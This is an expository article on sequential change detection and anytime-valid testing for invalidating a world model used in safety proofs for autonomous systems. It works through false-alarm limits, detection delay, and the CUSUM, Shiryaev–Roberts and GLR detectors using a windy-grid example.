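# Sequential change detection and anytime-valid tests for invalidating a world model

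## What it takes to show that a world model is wrong

A world model is a mathematical description that gives, after any history of observations and actions, the probabilities of what comes next. Engineers use such models to prove properties of an autonomous system before they switch it on, for example that a robot will reach its target or that a controller will keep a vehicle in its lane with a stated probability. The proof is about the model, so whether it holds for the real system depends on how well the model matches reality, which has to be checked with data. Two branches of statistics provide ways to do this while the data are still arriving. Sequential change detection looks for the moment when a stream of observations stops following its old distribution. Anytime-valid testing provides tests whose limit on false alarms holds no matter how long they run or when someone checks the results.

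In formal verification, "world model" usually means a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. In machine learning, it usually means a trained network. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the learned kind as an internal state computed from the history, together with a predictive distribution over the next state, observation, reward and safety cost, given the action. The difference matters less for testing, because a test needs only a probability for the next observation, fixed before that observation arrives.

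*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example in which an agent stands in one of N cells in a line and chooses at each step to move left or right. In the model, the intended move succeeds with probability 0.75, and otherwise the agent slips to the opposite neighbour. A move off the end of the line leaves the agent where it is. On the real line, a wind blowing to the right shifts 0.2 of probability to the right-hand neighbour, so a right move succeeds with probability 0.95 and a left move with probability 0.55.

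### Why the proof lapses

Suppose an engineer proves a bound on how long an agent that always moves left needs to cover ten cells. In the model, each move gains 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 cells on average, so the trip takes about 20 steps. With the wind, the average gain drops to 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 cells, and the trip takes about 100 steps. The derivation is correct, but it assumes a line without wind.

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Monitoring* that verification computes the probability that a policy meets its specification in the model. Applying that result to the deployed system assumes that the model agrees with the real environment. If some parameters differ from the start, or change later, the result does not describe the system. They argue that only a monitor running alongside the system can provide assurance that the assumption holds. Tests before deployment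 can also reveal a bad model, but they cannot detect changes that happen afterwards, such as the wind picking up.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) base a research programme for advanced AI on proofs of this kind. The systems they propose have a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows, relative to the model, that the AI system meets the specification. They expect the model to be imperfect, and in a footnote they give a bound for the simplest case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and the proof covers all n steps, one should believe that the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound falls to about 0.37 after 1,000 steps. It also requires a value of ε that remains valid after deployment, which the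 proof does not provide.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the relevant parts of the world model to be open to audit or monitoring at run time. During deployment, they would check for signs that the model is inaccurate and disable the AI system if any appear. Nobody can safely disable the controller of a moving car, so they add a trustworthy backup system that brings the car into a safe state. Their sketch of an autonomous vehicle includes monitors for the assumptions about its "operational design domain", the conditions for which the engineers designed it. Outside those conditions, the backup must still meet a smaller core specification. They also suggest putting a time limit on verified behaviour, so that the system shuts down or goes into a safe mode if no fresh verification succeeds by the deadline.

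Critics such as Andrew Dickson, who wrote an essay on the limits of formal verification, argued that any such guarantee concerns a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one co-author of the position paper, replies in part that a model can be sound without being exact. It may specify only that a temperature stays below 50, not its exact value, and the guarantee applies to the real system as long as the real dynamics fall within what the model allows. For cases in which they do not, the reply points to a runtime monitor that compares observations with predictions and triggers a more conservative policy when they disagree. Its example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that treats the contact between soft rubber and ball as three extra springs. Nobody has certified an error bound for the springs,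 but a monitor could detect that real data deviate from this model and hand over to a backup controller.

The argument depends on the monitor more than its place in the essay suggests. Soundness is a claim about the world that no proof inside the model can establish, and the monitor is the part of the design that tests it after deployment. But the proposal is still an architecture, and it does not specify how far the data must deviate from the model, or over how many steps, before the system should give up its main controller, or how often false alarms will make it do so.

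### The model as a hypothesis

Kurečka and colleagues turn the task into a statistical test with the model as the null hypothesis. Write h for the history so far, p(x | h) for the probability that the model gives to the next observation x, and q(x | h) for the true probability, which nobody sees. The hypothesis is that q equals p after every history that can occur. A monitor is a rule that reads the history at each step and outputs 0 (carry on) or 1 (alarm). If τ is the time of the first alarm, the monitor is valid at level α when

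P(τ < ∞) ≤ α whenever the hypothesis is true.

The limit on false alarms applies to the whole run, even if the run never ends. The goal is to find monitors that meet this limit and raise the alarm soon after the world departs from the model. The environment can be non-stationary, and its next step can depend on its entire past.

If the agent on the line jumps two cells, an outcome with probability zero under the model, that single observation shows that the model is wrong, and no statistics are needed. Error is harder to show when everything that happens is possible under the model and only the frequencies differ from the model's predictions.

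Almost nobody believes the hypothesis in its strict form, because a model estimated from finite data is nearly certain to be slightly off. Its owner would learn nothing new from an alarm about one such model. Kurečka and colleagues therefore work with robust models, which give a set of allowed probabilities. On the line, they allow the intended move any success probability from 0.65 to 0.85. The two windy values, 0.95 and 0.55, fall outside that range.

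### Looking at every step

The p-value of an ordinary significance test is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Rejecting the hypothesis when p ≤ 0.05 gives a false-positive rate of 5 per cent if the analyst fixes the sample size beforehand and tests the data once. That rate does not hold if the analyst tests after each observation and rejects the first time p ≤ 0.05.

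A monitor tests the model repeatedly as data arrive. If the tests were independent and each used the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive in k tests would be 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which passes one half at the fourteenth test. Tests on a growing sample share data, so the actual chance rises more slowly, but it keeps rising. A standard test on n observations compares the running sum of deviations with a fixed multiple of √n (1.96 standard deviations, for the 5 per cent level). By the law of the iterated logarithm, a sum of pure noise makes excursions of order √(2n log log n), which eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √n. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, conclude that, for typical tests, someone who stops as soon as p ≤ α will reject a true hypothesis with probability 1.

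That statement is about unlimited samples, but simulations show that the problem arises early enough to matter. In *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online A/B tests, a standard z-test applied repeatedly to pure noise reached more than twice its nominal false-positive rate with 10,000 observations, even under a stopping rule that took post-hoc power into account. A robot that makes ten observations a second reaches that number in about 17 minutes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a similar simulation of surveys in which people choose between two profiles. The simulated respondents chose at random, and the test ran 241 times, after every tenth respondent from the 100th to the 2,500th. Over 1,000 simulated surveys, the conventional p-value produced false positives at a rate far above 5 per cent, while the rate for an anytime-valid version of the same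 test stayed below 5 per cent.

Experimenters can decide not to check their results until all the data are in, though many check earlier. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion, partly because her team had run subjects in batches and checked the effect along the way. A monitor has to check during the run, because an alarm at the end comes too late to be useful. Dividing α among the checks (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the overall probability of a false alarm within α, but the threshold becomes stricter with every check, and in a run without a fixed end it keeps getting stricter indefinitely.

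### What silence means

A month without an alarm from a valid monitor is not a second safety proof, because validity only limits false alarms. A rule that never raises an alarm is valid at every level α, yet it detects nothing. Even a monitor that can detect departures from the model may miss one that is too small for the data so far, too recent, or in cells that the agent has not visited. For Henzinger and colleagues, a record of good predictions gives no reason to reject the model, but without assumptions about the environment it covers only the steps already taken.

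A world model can also be wrong because it lacks a variable altogether. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car turning left across traffic as a pedestrian is about to step out from behind an obstacle. If the model does not represent the space behind the obstacle, better calibration of its probabilities cannot make it account for the pedestrian. Months of accurate forecasts about visible traffic would not reveal the omission either.

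### Four claims one can test

"The model is right" combines several claims, and a proof seldom needs all of them. The strongest is that every transition probability is correct, or lies in its allowed interval. On the windy line, that claim is false for both moves at every position.

Calibration is a weaker requirement. For example, outcomes to which the model gives a 75 per cent chance should happen about 75 per cent of the time. A monitor for forecasts can pool evidence from all states, which helps when the agent rarely visits the same state twice. But pooling can also hide the fault. If the agent moves left and right equally often, the overall success rate of its moves on the windy line is (0.95 + 0.55)/2 = 0.75, exactly as forecast. Kurečka and colleagues show that a monitor which uses only the predicted probabilities, and ignores which way the agent moved, cannot detect the wind in this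 case.

An engineer without usable probabilities can still test whether the data are stable over time. The usual formal definition of stability is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally probable. A wind that rises at step 500 makes the agent's success record unstable, but if the wind has blown since the first step, the record can be stable and still contradict the model. Exchangeability is also a poor fit for the agent's successive positions, because each position depends on the one before.

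The narrowest claim to test is the condition that the proof used. Many proofs about stochastic systems rest on a certificate, a function of the state whose expected value must meet a condition, such as falling by a set amount at each step. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests only this condition. In its example, a robot approaches a target in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4. The certificate is the robot's distance to the target, which falls by 0.005 per step on average. A hill on the way raises the slip probability by as much as *a*, so the expected change at the steepest point is −0.005 + 0.02*a*. Any hill therefore violates the required decrease of 0.005, although the robot drifts backwards on average only where *a* exceeds 1/4.

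The meaning of an alarm therefore depends on the claim being tested. On the windy line, the wind leaves an agent moving left with an average gain of 0.1 cells per step. A certificate that requires an average gain of 0.05 still holds, but one that requires 0.2 fails. A monitor of the full transition probabilities would be right to raise an alarm in both cases, even though the proof would still be valid in the first.

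### How much one observation is worth

The speed at which data can refute a model depends on what the world does instead. Take the windy line as the rival description. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability under the rival divided by its probability under the model. Over several steps the ratios multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. Simple division of the probabilities on the line gives:

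| Move | Outcome | Model | With wind | Likelihood ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | success | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.267 | +0.236 |
| Right | slip | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.200 | −1.609 |
| Left | success | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.733 | −0.310 |
| Left | slip | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.800 | +0.588 |

For an agent moving right, each success is weak evidence for the wind, and one slip cancels nearly seven successes. But in the wind slips are rare. The average log ratio per right move, when the wind is blowing, is

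0.95 × 0.236 + 0.05 × (−1.609) ≈ 0.144.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the true distribution q from the model's distribution p. The general formula is Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is positive whenever the two distributions differ. If the model is correct, the average is 0.75 × 0.236 + 0.25 × (−1.609) ≈ −0.225, and the running sum drifts downwards. Twenty right moves in the wind bring the sum to about 2.9 on average, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 18.

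Left moves yield only 0.55 × (−0.310) + 0.45 × 0.588 ≈ 0.094 nats each on average. Detecting the same wind takes about 50% longer if the agent keeps moving left, so how fast evidence against the model builds up depends on the agent's own actions.

This assumes that the monitor tests for the correct rival, which gives the highest possible average, 0.144 nats per move to the right. If the monitor instead tests for a milder wind, in which moves to the right succeed with probability 0.85, the average under the true wind is 0.093 nats. If it tests for a wind from the other side, in which they succeed with probability 0.55, the average is −0.265 nats, so the evidence against the model tends to fall for as long as the true wind blows.

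## Setting the false-alarm limit and what it costs in delay

A monitor that adds up log likelihood ratios needs a threshold for raising the alarm. A lower threshold detects the wind sooner but also stops the agent more often on a calm line. The usual approach is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, then look for the monitor with the shortest delay under that limit.

### Two error targets

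Let P∞ and E∞ denote probability and expectation when the model holds forever. The limit α from the previous section applies to the false-alarm probability P∞(τ < ∞), where τ is the time of the first alarm. The average run length E∞[τ] is the mean number of steps to the first false alarm. The usual target is E∞[τ] ≥ γ for some large γ, such as 10,000.

No monitor can combine a false-alarm probability below 1 with a finite average run length:

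- If P∞(τ < ∞) ≤ α < 1, then τ = ∞ with probability at least 1 − α, so E∞[τ] = ∞.
- If E∞[τ] < ∞, then τ is finite with probability 1, so a false alarm is certain to come eventually.

*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) gives the example of independent tests that each raise a false alarm with probability 1/γ. The first false alarm then takes γ steps on average, and one eventually occurs with probability 1. With γ = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 10,000 steps is about 63%.

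*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) recommends limiting the false-alarm probability when a false alarm is unacceptable, and setting a run length when occasional ones are tolerable. For a safety monitor, the choice depends mostly on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm ends the mission for good, the probability of a false alarm over the whole run matters. If the robot only slows down until an operator has checked it and restarted the monitor, the frequency of false alarms matters. At ten observations a second, even a run length of 1,000,000 means a false alarm about every 28 hours. For missions of known length H, there is a third target, P∞(τ ≤ H) ≤ α, which Song lists alongside the other two.

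### Early alarms behind a long run length

Suppose a monitor tosses a coin at the first step, raises the alarm on heads, and otherwise waits until step 20,000 to raise it. Its average run length is 10,000.5, yet half of all runs end in a false alarm at once. The run length is only a mean, and a few very long runs can make up for many short ones. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, cites a warning to this effect by Yajun Mei from 2008 and describes a stronger requirement that rules such monitors out:

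P∞(τ ≤ t) ≤ t/γ for every t.

With γ = 10,000, this requirement limits the probability of an alarm to at most 0.0001 at the first step and at most 0.05 within 500 steps. An e-detector is a statistic that combines evidence from all possible starting times of a change. Ramdas shows that every monitor built from an e-detector meets both this requirement and the run-length target.

Some very simple monitors also meet the false-alarm limit. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) considers a rule that raises the alarm whenever the current step's p-value is at most α. The chance of a false alarm by step m is at most mα, even if the p-values depend on one another. If each p-value is valid given the past, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1/α. Without that condition, the guaranteed minimum is about half that.

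### Measuring the delay

If the change comes after step T, the detection delay is τ − T. Its average depends on T and on the observations up to that point. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed taking the worst case over both. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, write his criterion as

sup over T of ess sup E_T[(τ − T)⁺ | X₁, …, X_T],

where E_T is the expectation when the change follows step T, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. The "ess sup" selects the least favourable history, leaving out only histories of probability zero. Moshe Pollak's criterion of 1985 also takes the worst T, but it averages over all histories without an alarm so far:

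sup over T of E_T[τ − T | τ > T].

Pollak's delay never exceeds Lorden's. The gap depends on how much the monitor's past can slow it down. For example, a monitor that tracks the success rate of the last 50 right moves reacts most slowly if all 50 were slips, because the wind must first replace them with successes. On a calm line, that history has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰. Lorden's criterion counts the resulting delay in full, but that delay adds almost nothing to Pollak's average.

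Lorden's worst-case measure makes sense if past data can influence the change. Shin and colleagues allow this, as if an adversary watched the stream and chose when the change happens. A floor that wears out where a robot has slipped most often would be a rough example. For changes with an outside cause, such as the weather, Pollak's average is usually more informative. The coin-tossing monitor does badly on both measures. If the change comes right after step 1 and the coin landed on tails, the delay is 19,999 steps.

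### The least delay that a limit allows

For the false-alarm probability, the lower bound on delay has a short proof. Assume that the wind blows from the start, that the steps are independent, and that the monitor is certain to detect the wind eventually. Let D be the KL divergence per step, S the sum of log likelihood ratios at the alarm, and E₀ the expectation in the wind. Then

α ≥ P∞(τ < ∞) = E₀[exp(−S)] ≥ exp(−E₀[S]) = exp(−D · E₀[τ]).

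The first equality holds because exp(−S) is the probability of the data under the model divided by their probability in the wind. The next step is Jensen's inequality, and the last is Wald's identity, by which the expected sum equals the expected number of steps times the average gain per step. Taking logarithms gives

E₀[τ] ≥ log(1/α) / D.

Lorden's lower bound for the run length has the same form but is asymptotic. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give it as (log γ / D)(1 + o(1)), where o(1) vanishes as γ grows, and state it for Pollak's criterion as well.

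A rough count shows where it comes from. Suppose a monitor detects the wind within about d steps, whenever the wind starts, and a calm run is divided into stretches of d steps. The outcomes that set off the alarm in the wind have a log ratio of around D·d, so on a calm line they occur with a probability of around exp(−D·d) per stretch. A false alarm should come within about exp(D·d) stretches, or d·exp(D·d) steps. A run length of γ then requires D·d + log d ≥ log γ. When γ is very large, log d is small compared with D·d, so the smallest d is about log γ / D.

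CUSUM attains Lorden's bound as γ grows. It keeps a running sum and restarts it whenever it falls below zero. In the wind, the sum gains D per step, so it reaches a threshold of log γ after about log γ / D steps.

Both bounds assume a single known distribution before the change, whereas a robust model allows a set of distributions. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) shows that for small α, the smallest divergence from any allowed distribution replaces D. But the delay theory can fail for a robust model when only the run length is constrained. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, constructs a case in which evidence cannot grow at any positive rate, yet a detector has a run length between γ and γ + 2 under every allowed distribution and a worst-case delay of at most two steps. The theory holds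 again if the detector must also satisfy P∞(τ ≤ n) ≤ n/γ for every n, which is a second reason to include this stronger requirement in a specification.

### Strict limits are cheap, subtle changes are not

The next table gives log(1/α)/D and log γ/D for an agent that always moves right on the line, first in the wind of the running example and then in two milder winds.

| Limit | Success 0.95 (D = 0.144) | Success 0.85 (D = 0.030) | Success 0.80 (D = 0.007) |
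|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm probability 0.05, change at the start | 21 steps | 101 | 428 |
| False-alarm probability 0.001, change at the start | 48 | 232 | 987 |
| Average run length 10,000 | 64 | 309 | 1,315 |
| Average run length 1,000,000 | 96 | 464 | 1,973 |

The first two rows are true minimums for the mean delay. In the first column, a monitor that is given the wind comes within two steps of them, because each success adds only 0.236 to the sum, so the sum can't overshoot the threshold by much. The run-length rows are less exact. Keeping the log d term in the count above gives about 39 steps instead of 64 for a run length of 10,000, so a good detector may have a shorter delay than the table lists in those rows.

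Making the limit ten times stricter adds log(10)/D steps of delay, which is 16 in the strongest wind. Each step in the wind multiplies the evidence by a constant factor on average, so making the run length a hundred times longer adds only 32 steps.

Small changes take longer to detect because the divergence D shrinks with the square of the change. For a small shift δ in a success probability p, D is about δ²/(2p(1 − p)), so half the shift takes roughly four times as long to detect. The delays in the table for 0.85 and 0.80, which are shifts of 0.10 and 0.05 from 0.75, are close to this ratio. A more tolerant model also lengthens the delay. The robust model allows success probabilities up to 0.85, so the test must distinguish the strong wind from 0.85 instead of 0.75. The divergence falls to 0.051, and the delay at a false-alarm probability of 0.05 rises from 21 steps to 59.

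### Late changes under a lifetime limit

The figure of 21 steps applies only if the wind blows from the first step. A single running sum loses 0.225 per right move on a calm line, so after 1,000 calm moves it stands near −225. It then takes about 1,560 moves in the wind to bring the sum back to zero. To avoid this, the monitor can start a new test at every step, but all these tests must share one lifetime false-alarm limit, α. As Song explains, if the test that starts at step s has a false-alarm probability of at most α_s, the α_s must add up to no more than α. They must therefore become small eventually, so late tests need stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

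One way to divide α is to give the test that starts at step s a share of α_s = α/(s(s + 1)). These shares add up to exactly α. With α = 0.05, the test that starts at step 10,000 has a share of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and needs about 149 steps to detect the strong wind. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use shares that shrink more slowly, roughly like 1/(s log² s), which would reduce the delay to about 116 steps.

They also prove that some extra delay of this kind is unavoidable. For changes late in the first N steps, no detector with a lifetime limit can guarantee a detection window much shorter than log N / D. The reason is again the number of stretches. The change might come in any of N/d stretches, each with a false-alarm risk of about exp(−D·d), and the risks together must stay within α. Detecting a change at time T therefore takes about log(1/α)/D steps plus another log T / D, which is 64 steps at T = 10,000.

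A run-length target avoids this extra delay because it gives every starting time the same weight. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) builds both kinds of monitor from almost the same formula. If the evidence from every starting time has weight 1 and the alarm threshold is A, the average run length is at least A, and the chance of a false alarm by step m is at most m/A. If the weights sum to at most 1 and the threshold is 1/α, the lifetime false-alarm probability is at most α.

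The bound m/A is useful for missions of known length. For 10,000 steps and a false-alarm probability of 0.05, A = 10,000/0.05 = 200,000 is enough. The delay is then about 85 steps whenever the wind starts. If it starts at the end of the mission, this is about 30 steps shorter than the delay with the slowly shrinking shares.

### Setting the limit from costs

Suppose a needless stop costs c_F, each step in a changed world costs c_D, and real changes come every m steps on average. If the monitor restarts after each false alarm, there are about m/γ false alarms per real change, so the expected cost per change is

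(m/γ) · c_F + c_D · (log γ)/D.

Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives the best run length:

γ = m · D · c_F / c_D.

For example, suppose the wind changes once in 100,000 steps and a needless stop is as bad as 50 steps in the wind. Then γ is about 720,000 and the delay is about 94 steps. False alarms add the equivalent of another 7 steps per change, bringing the total to about 101. Setting γ ten times too high raises the total to 110, while setting it ten times too low raises it to 147. An engineer who knows only roughly how bad a needless stop is compared with a delay should therefore err towards the longer run length.

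Wang and Xie describe the trade-off as minimising −(run length) + λ · (delay) for some weight λ. This objective is useful for comparing detectors with the same run length, but not for choosing the run length. Delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so once γ is large enough, raising it further always lowers the total. The objective has to depend on the number of false alarms, as in the formula above. A Bayesian treatment also puts a probability on each possible time of change.

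When an alarm ends the mission, the corresponding choice is α = p · c_D / (D · c_F), where p is the probability, assumed small, that the world changes during the mission. The extra log T does not depend on α, so it drops out. If p = 0.1 and a needless abort is as bad as 200 steps in the wind, α is about 0.0035.

These formulas need a value for D, and the natural choice is the smallest change that would break the proof. They also assume that every step in the changed world does the same harm, which is wrong if the robot reaches a cliff after 15 steps. The engineer can then use the lower bound to check whether monitoring can work at all. A monitor that detects the strong wind in 15 steps on average must have a false-alarm probability of at least exp(−0.144 × 15) ≈ 0.12, even if the wind blows from the start. If that is too high, a better detector will not help, and the engineer has to give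 the robot more room before the cliff or more informative observations at each step.

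## CUSUM and other likelihood-ratio detectors

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945 adds up the log likelihood ratios of the observations and stops when the sum leaves an interval around zero. The test accepts the rival description if the sum rises above the interval, and the model if it falls below. If the interval runs from −4.6 to +4.6 (4.6 is log 100), each kind of error has a probability of at most 1%. For an agent moving right on the windy line, the test needs about 32 moves if the wind is blowing and about 23 if the line is calm. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, for independent and identically distributed observations, no test with error probabilities as small needs fewer observations on average, whether the model or its rival is true. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews this result and much of the theory that followed.

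Deciding that the model is right is of little use in monitoring, because the wind may rise one step later. Without its lower threshold, the test never makes that decision, but it becomes the single running sum from the previous section, which needs about 1,560 windy moves to offset 1,000 calm ones.

### Page's recursion

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page solved this problem by not letting the sum fall below zero. If z is the log likelihood ratio of the latest observation, his CUSUM statistic (for "cumulative sum") is

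S = max(0, previous S + z), starting from S = 0,

and the alarm comes when S reaches a threshold b. The same number is the largest sum of log ratios over all possible starting times of a change, including a change that has yet to come, for which the sum is empty. CUSUM therefore gives the same alarms as a new one-sided Wald test started at every step, but it stores only one number.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all starting times, where CUSUM takes the largest. With L = exp(z) for the likelihood ratio of the latest observation, its recursion is

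R = (1 + previous R) · L, starting from R = 0.

On the windy line, a successful right move adds 0.236 to S and a slip subtracts 1.609, except that S never falls below zero. The next table shows both statistics over one made-up run of right moves.

| Next observations | CUSUM, S | Shiryaev–Roberts, R |
|---|---|---|
| 5 successes | 1.18 | 10.7 |
| 1 slip | 0 | 2.3 |
| 10 successes | 2.36 | 70.7 |
| 1 slip | 0.75 | 14.3 |
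| 20 successes | 5.48 | 2,154 |
| 1 slip | 3.87 | 431 |

With a threshold of log(10,000) = 9.21 for S, CUSUM raises an alarm after another 23 successes, or 61 moves in all. With the corresponding threshold of 10,000 for R, Shiryaev–Roberts raises one after another 14. Starting from zero, CUSUM needs at least 39 successes in a row and Shiryaev–Roberts at least 33.

### Why the thresholds guarantee a run length

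The proof for Shiryaev–Roberts takes a few lines. If the model is right, L averages Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1, where p is the model's distribution and q the rival's. The expected next value of R is therefore 1 + R, so R grows by exactly one per step on average. When the alarm comes at time τ, the expected value of R equals the expected number of steps. But R is then at least the threshold A, so

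E∞[τ] = E∞[R at the alarm] ≥ A.

The largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum, so exp(S) can't reach A before R does. CUSUM with threshold log A therefore also has an average run length of at least A. Lorden's more general 1971 argument applies to any test whose false-alarm probability is at most α. If the monitor starts a fresh copy at every step and stops as soon as any copy raises an alarm, the average run length is at least 1/α.

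For Shiryaev–Roberts the guarantee is nearly exact. On the line, one step can carry R past 10,000 by at most a factor of 1.267, so the run length lies between 10,000 and about 12,700. For CUSUM the guarantee is much looser. One can divide a calm run into cycles that end when the sum returns to zero or reaches the threshold. By a renewal-theory approximation that Wang and Xie give, a cycle lasts 4.9 moves on average and about one in 17,700 ends in an alarm, so the run length is about 87,000. Lowering the threshold from 9.21 to about 7.04 would still give a run length of about 10,000 and would cut the delay by 15 steps, provided the model is exact enough to trust this calculation.

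With thresholds matched in this way, CUSUM needs about 30 consecutive successes from zero and Shiryaev–Roberts about 32. Shiryaev–Roberts was six steps faster at equal nominal thresholds because its actual run length was shorter. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) also reports that the two need quite different thresholds for the same false-alarm rate.

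A long average run length can hide many early false alarms, as it did for the coin-tossing monitor. These two detectors avoid this problem because, as the threshold grows, their time to a false alarm becomes approximately exponential, so the mean determines the whole distribution. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* proves this result. With an average run length of 10,000 steps, about 5% of runs without a change raise a false alarm within 500 steps.

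### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

Lorden proved that CUSUM attains the smallest worst-case delay in the limit of long run lengths. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that this holds for any run length γ. If the threshold makes CUSUM's run length exactly γ, no detector with a run length of at least γ has a smaller delay under Lorden's criterion. The theorem assumes that observations are independent and that the designer knows the distributions before and after the change.

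CUSUM suits this criterion because its worst history is easy to identify. The sum starts at zero and never falls below it, so the delay is longest when the sum is at zero as the change occurs. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) uses this to show that the worst cases of Lorden and Pollak coincide for CUSUM, and that both equal the delay for a change at the first step. An engineer can therefore estimate the worst-case delay by simulating runs in which the wind blows from the start. On the line, with a threshold of 9.21, this delay is about 61 steps.

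Shiryaev–Roberts exactly minimizes a different quantity, the average delay when the change comes after a long time in which the detector has restarted after each false alarm. In the comparisons that Bartroff and Tartakovsky report, CUSUM is faster for early changes and Shiryaev–Roberts is faster for late ones. A robot that runs for weeks between changes is closer to the late case. But both detectors have a delay of log γ / D to first order, so the choice between them matters less than the choice of distributions in the ratio.

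### Observations that depend on the past

The agent's positions are not independent, since each depends on the one before. Both recursions still work if the ratio is conditional on the history h:

z = log( q(x | h) / p(x | h) ).

In a Markov decision process, the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the monitor looks up one entry in each of two tables. On the line, it uses the likelihood ratios for the action the agent just took, right or left. If the agent alternates between the two in the wind, the statistic grows by an average of (0.144 + 0.094)/2 = 0.119 per step and reaches 9.21 after about 77 steps.

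The run-length proof still holds, because given any history the ratio still averages 1 under the model. For the delay, Tze Leung Lai proved in 1998 that this generalised CUSUM is optimal to first order if the average log ratio after the change settles at a positive constant, whatever happened before it. That constant replaces D in the formula for the delay. The condition would fail for an agent that spends long periods in cells without wind.

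In a state-space model, the monitor receives only noisy measurements of a hidden state. It compares the probabilities that the model and the rival assign to the next measurement, averaged over the possible states. Suppose a sensor misreports the outcome of one in ten right moves. The model then predicts a reported success with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and the rival with probability 0.86. The divergence drops from 0.144 to 0.070, and the time to reach 9.21 rises from 64 steps to 131.

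If the sensor reports positions instead, its errors affect several predictions, and the monitor needs a filter, an algorithm that updates the probabilities of the hidden states after each measurement. The rival's filter should start from the probabilities the model's filter had computed when the wind rose. These differ for each possible starting time, so the exact calculation needs a separate filter for each, and the simple recursion no longer works. Running a single filter for the rival from the first step takes less computation, but its predictions are slightly wrong just after a late change, which may lengthen the detection delay. The run-length guarantee still holds, because it requires only that the monitor fix some probability distribution q before each measurement arrives.

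### When the strength of the wind is unknown

So far we have assumed that the wind's effect on the agent's moves is known. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) drops this assumption. For every possible starting time, it finds the rival that best fits the observations since then, and it uses the largest of the resulting log ratios. Suppose 34 of the last 40 right moves succeeded. The best-fitting rival for this stretch has success probability 0.85 and a log ratio of +1.2, while a rival with success probability 0.95 has a log ratio of −1.6.

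Lorden showed that this detector achieves the smallest delay to first order for every rival in a large class of one-parameter families, which includes success probabilities. But the GLR chooses its rival after seeing the data, so its ratio no longer averages 1 under the model, and a threshold of log γ no longer guarantees a run length of γ. Lorden also bounded the false-alarm probability of a single such test with threshold b by

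exp(−b) · (1 + b/D_min),

where D_min is the divergence of the mildest rival in the search. If the search covers success probabilities from 0.85 upwards, a guaranteed run length of 10,000 requires a threshold of about 15.5 instead of 9.21. In the strong wind, that means about 107 steps instead of 64. Bartroff and Tartakovsky call the bound usually too pessimistic. A sharper approximation allows a lower threshold, but it does not guarantee the run length.

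A mixture detector averages the likelihood ratio over the possible rivals with weights chosen in advance. An average of ratios that each have mean 1 also has mean 1, so the original threshold remains valid. For example, a detector can run three Shiryaev–Roberts recursions, for success probabilities of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and raise the alarm when their average reaches 10,000. The average is at least a third of the largest of the three, so in the strong wind, not knowing which probability is right delays the alarm by at most about log(3)/0.144, or 8 steps. When the success probability is 0.85, the same factor of three adds about 37 steps. Shin and colleagues build many of their e-detectors from averages of this kind, which also work without likelihoods.

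The exact GLR and mixtures over a continuous range of rivals generally have no such recursion, so the monitor has to keep its data and reconsider every starting time at each step. After a day at ten observations a second, there are 864,000 starting times. Window-limited versions consider only the last w starting times. Lai showed in 1998 that they lose nothing to first order if w is chosen well, even for dependent data. Wang and Xie give log γ / D_min as the minimum window length, which is 309 steps for γ = 10,000 and a mildest rival of 0.85.

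| Detector | What it assumes about the change | Memory after t steps | Work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts | one known rival | constant | constant |
| Average of m Shiryaev–Roberts statistics | one of m rivals, at least roughly | m numbers | m updates |
| GLR | a parametric family | generally grows with t | generally grows at least with t |
| Window-limited GLR | a parametric family and a smallest change | w observations | at least proportional to w |

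The computing requirements in the table assume independent observations. With dependent data, even a window-limited detector may need the whole history to compute the conditional probabilities, unless they depend on only a fixed number of past steps. Not knowing the size of the change also remains partly a problem, because the best window length depends on it. If the window length w is too short for a mild wind, old evidence drops out before the total can reach the threshold.

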